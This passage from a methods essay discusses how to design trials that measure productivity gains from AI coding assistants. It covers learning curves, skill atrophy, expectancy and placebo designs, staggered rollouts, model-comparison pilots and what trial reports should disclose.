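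If researchers train everyone to use the AI before randomizing, the control group then has to work without a tool it has just got used to. If they randomize first and train only the AI group, their analysis must still include the people in that group who don't reach the required level of skill. Otherwise, they would be comparing the fastest learners in one group with everyone in the other.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned simpler measures. Researchers can test people's skill with AI during recruitment, or sort them by experience and randomize within each level. The second method makes the groups comparable in experience and lets researchers see whether experienced users gain more, but it doesn't make anyone more skilled with AI.

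Surgical trials have a similar problem. A surgeon who has performed one operation hundreds of times and another only a few times will probably get better results with the familiar one, even if the other is better when experts perform it. In an expertise-based trial, which Devereaux and colleagues advocated in the *BMJ* in 2005, researchers randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who already specializes in one of the two operations.

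A trial of AI assistants could randomly assign each task either to someone who routinely works with AI or to someone who routinely works without it. Nobody would have to learn a new method or give up a preferred one, so the design would reduce errors from learning, atrophy and disappointment. But randomization would balance only the tasks, not the people. If the AI users were more able or worked for better-equipped employers, the trial would overstate the tool's benefit, and adding more tasks would not fix this. The researchers would need many people of each kind and a measure of their ability from before they started using AI. They would also need tasks that anyone in the field could do, which rules out most of the work in METR's trials, because those developers were working on projects they had known for years.

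### Varying when people start

Researchers can also randomize how long people have had the tool. They might give it to some participants a year before a common test date, to others three months or one month before, and to the rest on the day itself. Everyone then does similar tasks with the same version of the tool. Comparing the groups' task times with the tool shows how A(t) changes with exposure, and comparing their times on some tasks without it shows how U(t) changes.

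All the groups use the same version of the tool, so nobody can mistake an improvement in the tool for learning by its users. The design still doesn't separate learning from fading enthusiasm, so the trial would also need a measure of effort. Some people must wait a year, and splitting the participants into four groups leaves each comparison with half as many people as in a two-group trial.

A company can do something similar by introducing a tool to its teams in random order. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considered such staggered rollouts underused. Companies often can't give a new system to everyone at once, so staggering the rollout adds little expense. The company does have to keep the order random, even though it might prefer to start with the keenest team.

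In a staggered rollout, analysts should compare teams that have the tool with teams that have not started yet, but they can easily use a team that is still learning instead. Suppose one team starts in January and is still learning, so its time per task falls from 90 minutes in March to 85 in May. A second team starts in April, and its time falls from 100 minutes to 95 over the same months. Subtracting the first team's five-minute improvement from the second's gives an estimated effect of zero for the second team, even if the tool helped it. Once the last team has the tool, there are no teams left to compare against, and the rollout can no longer measure the lasting effect.

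Sometimes an outside event determines who can use a tool. From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive left all of Anthropic's customers without its Fable 5 model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this suspension as a natural experiment. It tracks the share of Fable 5 users' pull requests that projects accepted before the model's release, while it was available, during the suspension and after its return. It compares these users with developers who never used Fable 5.

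Users did not choose when to stop using Fable 5, which removes one kind of selection. They still had weaker models during the suspension, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker AI, not between AI and no AI. Users lacked Fable 5 both before its release and during the suspension, but by the suspension they had got used to having it. If their acceptance rate was lower during the suspension than before the release, relative to the comparison group, dependence on the stronger model would be one possible reason.

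Nineteen days is a short time to see this. The result also assumes that, without the suspension, acceptance rates would have changed in the same way for users and never-users. Nobody can fully check that assumption, and people who adopt the newest model at once may well differ from those who never do. Acceptance is also partly a matter of opinion, and some developers accept their own changes, so for 2,019 of the pull requests the study recorded which account had accepted the work and whether anyone else had approved it.

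### Why a break does not reset a crossover trial

In a crossover trial, each person works for one period with the tool and one without it, in random order. Like task-level randomization, this compares people with themselves. Crossover trials of drugs add a washout, a break between periods long enough for the first drug to leave the body.

A break does not undo learning. Someone who came to understand a software library while using AI still understands it afterwards. Waiting alone doesn't restore lost skill either. Skill returns through unaided practice, if at all, so participants would have to work without AI during the break, and nobody knows how long it should last. Their skill with the assistant might fade in the meantime.

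Suppose a job takes people 80 minutes with AI and 100 minutes without it, but 110 minutes without it if they have just spent a period using it. If half the participants start with AI and half without, and they then switch, the average unaided time is 105 minutes and the estimated time saving is 24% instead of 20%. If using AI had instead taught people enough to cut their later unaided time to 90 minutes, the estimate would be 16%. Analysts can avoid the error by using only the first period, but then they lose half the data and can't compare each participant's times with and without AI.

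The carry-over is itself informative. Comparing the unaided work of people who started with AI (110 minutes) and people who started without it (100 minutes) gives U(t) − U* for one period of use. A long first period and no break between periods are best for measuring this difference.

METR's task-level randomization is in effect a crossover trial that switches conditions between tasks, with no washout. Carry-over can also affect experiments on expectations. In their sham experiment, von Felten and colleagues left out a mouse with real AI assistance, partly because its effects might have carried over into later conditions.

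### Separating belief from help

The easiest way to learn something about expectancy effects is to ask participants what they expect. Researchers should ask before assigning participants to groups, when the groups can differ only by chance, and again just afterward. The change between the two answers shows whether the assignment raised or lowered participants' expectations.

These answers do not isolate k_A − k_U. If people who expect more from AI also gain more, their optimism may have made them faster, or they may know that their work suits the tool. The questions are more useful for spotting the risk that the two groups differ in effort, which is less likely when both have similar hopes than when one is hopeful and the other disappointed.

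Blinded scoring allows a fair comparison of the quality of participants' work, though it doesn't change how they behave. In METR's second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the two conditions differ in what was produced as well as how long it took, and only a quality score can show which work was better. Blinded scoring requires time from expert graders and the removal of formatting that would reveal the condition. Asking graders afterwards to guess the condition gives some indication of whether the blinding worked.

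Researchers can isolate the effect of belief with a balanced placebo design, which psychologists developed in the 1970s for research on alcohol. They gave people tonic water with or without vodka and told them either that it contained vodka or that it didn't, which made four groups. The table gives invented completion times for a trial of an AI assistant that uses the same design.

| | Told they have AI | Told they have no AI |
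|---|---|---|
| Given AI | 76 min | 80 min |
| Not given AI | 98 min | 100 min |

An open trial compares only the 76 and the 100, which gives −24%. Comparing the two groups who were told they had no AI gives −20%, the effect of the tool when people don't believe they have it. Believing they have AI saves people two minutes when they don't have it and four when they do, which could happen if confident people make more use of the help. A sham experiment covers only the bottom row, where nobody has AI, so it would miss half of the four-minute effect.

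People who believe they are working without AI can receive its help only if it is hidden, for example in the ranking of search results or the warnings in a code editor, and a chat assistant can't be hidden this way. A more practical version gives everyone a real model, stronger or weaker, with a true or false description, as Morabito and colleagues did. If such an experiment timed the work and paid for speed, it could measure how much belief in a better model changes k_A, but not the disappointment of people without AI. Both versions need four groups, and researchers must deceive some participants and tell them afterwards, which may make those people suspicious of the next trial.

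### METR's comparison of two models

Trials that compare two real models can reduce expectancy effects without deception. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud piloted this design in the eight-hour trial on speeding up a fine-tuning script. METR published the pilot in November 2026.

The outcome was the script's performance after a given amount of work, not the time people took to finish. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed ratio of about 1.8. The goal was to shorten the script's running time, which a computer can measure, so a grader's opinion of AI can't affect the result.

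In terms of the error identity, the pilot compares A(t) for one model with A(t) for another. The comparison doesn't include unaided time, so a loss of unaided skill cannot make the baseline slower. Expectancy effects should also be smaller because both groups have real help, but people who know they have the older model may still feel that they got the worse assignment.

The design also avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Participants never have to work without AI, so people who dislike doing so have no reason to decline to join. They also can't withhold tasks, because the researchers choose the task.

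Learning can still bias the result if one model is harder to use than the other. In *Vibe Check*, a review of the successor model Fable 5.1, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recalled the first Fable as powerful but slow and hard to understand, a tool for the most committed users. If the pilot's participants had the same difficulty, eight hours was too short to show Fable 5's full advantage.

This design no longer compares AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.25 times as fast as they are unaided, Fable 5 makes them 1.25 × 1.8, or 2.25, times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.84 of their unaided speed, as the early-2025 tools did for METR's developers, Fable 5 makes them about 1.5 times as fast. The pilot's results are consistent with both. A third group doing the same task without AI would provide the missing comparison, and more people might agree to one unaided day than to months of unaided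 work.

The ratio of 1.8 also applies to only one level of performance. If Opus 4.6 users had made most of their progress in the first four hours, and Fable 5 users had got equally far in three, the ratio at that level would be only 1.3. Plotting performance against time for both groups shows whether the advantage grows as the work gets harder.

Counting only active human time has a similar trade-off. It solves the problem of logging hours while an agent runs by itself, which complicated METR's second trial, but it leaves out the time a model spends working alone between prompts. That time matters to a research team with a deadline, and Parrott and Shipper found that Fable 5.1 could run for days on a coding challenge.

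### METR's options and the interviewees' remedies

The pilot follows one of six options that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) listed in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* after their second trial had problems. The six were shorter and more intensive experiments, observational data, questionnaires, fixed tasks, evaluations of autonomous AI agents, and assigning each developer to one condition throughout. For each effect, the table lists the relevant options alongside the remedies from Paskov and colleagues' interviews.

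| Effect | METR's options | Paskov and colleagues' remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | Evaluations of agents alone, which have no participants | Blinded assessors and analysts; later analysis of logs |
| Refusal to take part | Short experiments, possibly with higher pay | Natural experiments and phased rollouts |
| Withheld tasks | Fixed tasks; one condition per person | Shared libraries of standard tasks |
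| Learning curve | None | Training, screening and randomizing within experience levels |
| Novelty | None | None |
| Skill atrophy | None | None |
| Secret AI use | Short experiments, if people comply better | Monitoring, blocked sites, amnesty |
| Changes to the model | Short experiments, which leave less time for updates | A version that the provider keeps fixed |

METR's list mostly addresses selection. Paskov and colleagues' list is broader and does more to address inexperience and cheating. Neither contains a direct remedy for lost skill or fading novelty, the two effects that become visible only over time.

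Some remedies also conflict. A short, well-paid experiment attracts people who would refuse a long one, but it measures newcomers to a tool at the start of their learning curve. It doesn't avoid atrophy either, because years of AI use may already have weakened participants' unaided skills. Assigning each person to one condition should reduce withholding and, over a long trial, let the control group recover some unaided skill, but METR expects it to increase refusals.

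Observational data cover months of normal work without asking anyone to give up AI. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. The same month, METR researcher Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could give an upper limit on productivity gains. Such records could show how people's use of a tool changes with experience, but they cannot replace a trial's no-AI group because they contain no unaided work.

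Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants when piloting a study. This is an inexpensive way to find out whether a task is broken or has an unintended shortcut, but it can't show how a person would react to being assigned to the group without the AI assistant.

### When the tool changes before the trial ends

The combined example needs a tool that stays the same for a year, and no leading model currently lasts that long. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* covers eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026, about one a month. Fable 5 was replaced even faster. Fable 5.1 was out by September 1, and Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing its successor in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* by November 16, two weeks before METR published the pilot on Fable 5.

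*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* compares developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched models, a design quick enough to keep up with upgrades. But unfamiliarity and excitement are strongest in the week after a switch. Developers also chose when to switch, so the study treats these comparisons as associations.

In a longer trial, researchers can freeze the model or let it change. Freezing it requires the provider's help and gives a clean estimate of how people learn one tool, but that tool may be obsolete by the time the result comes out. Paskov and colleagues explain that if the model changes for everyone at once, the comparison between the groups can remain valid, but the trial then estimates the effect of exposure to a changing system. If the model changes for some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments.

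For a forecast of research progress, the effect of a changing series of tools may be more useful than the lasting effect of a single tool, because researchers outside the trial also have to keep switching. The two effects can differ a great deal. If a tool requires 80 + 30/√k minutes for the k-th task, compared with 100 minutes without it, unlimited practice would bring the saving close to 20%. But if an equally good replacement arrives after every 25 tasks and people must learn it from scratch, their average time is about 90 minutes, a saving of only 10%. If each replacement requires half as much relearning, the average settles at about 85 minutes. The forecast should therefore include the slow start with each new tool, rather than subtract all of it as a learning error.

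How much experience carries over from one model to the next is therefore worth measuring. A year-long trial could randomly assign people to three groups: one that keeps the original model, one that gets every update, and one that starts at the end of the year with the latest model. Comparing the first two groups at the end would show how much the updates helped experienced users. Comparing the second and third would show how much a year of practice with earlier models helped people use the latest one. Estimating U* would still require a fourth group without AI.

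Some of this knowledge probably carries over to the next model, such as how to describe a task or check an answer, but knowledge of one model's typical mistakes may be useless or even misleading. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. If so, Fable 5.2 may also take less time to learn, and an older model's learning curve would then be a poor guide to a newer one's.

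### What a trial report should state

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies' reports often do not reveal whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task. Readers need that and several other facts to judge which way a result is likely to be wrong:

- The purpose of the estimate: the effect of one model now, its lasting effect, or the effect of a series of tools.
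- The exact models and settings, with the dates of any changes and whether both groups met them at the same time.
- How much experience participants had with this tool and with AI generally, what training they received, and how the result varies with exposure. The raw times in each condition should accompany the percentages, to show which of them has changed.
- When the people in the no-AI condition last used AI, what software they had in its place, and how much forbidden use the researchers found.
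- How many people declined to take part or left, in which condition, and for what reasons. If participants chose their own tasks, readers also need to know what they withheld and how much time they expected AI to save on it.
- What participants expected before and after they learned their assignment, and whether they knew which model they had.
- How participants earned their pay, since an hourly rate, a flat fee and a bonus for speed reward different amounts of effort.
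- Who or what recorded the time and judged the quality, whether the judges knew the condition, and whether time spent waiting for an agent counted.
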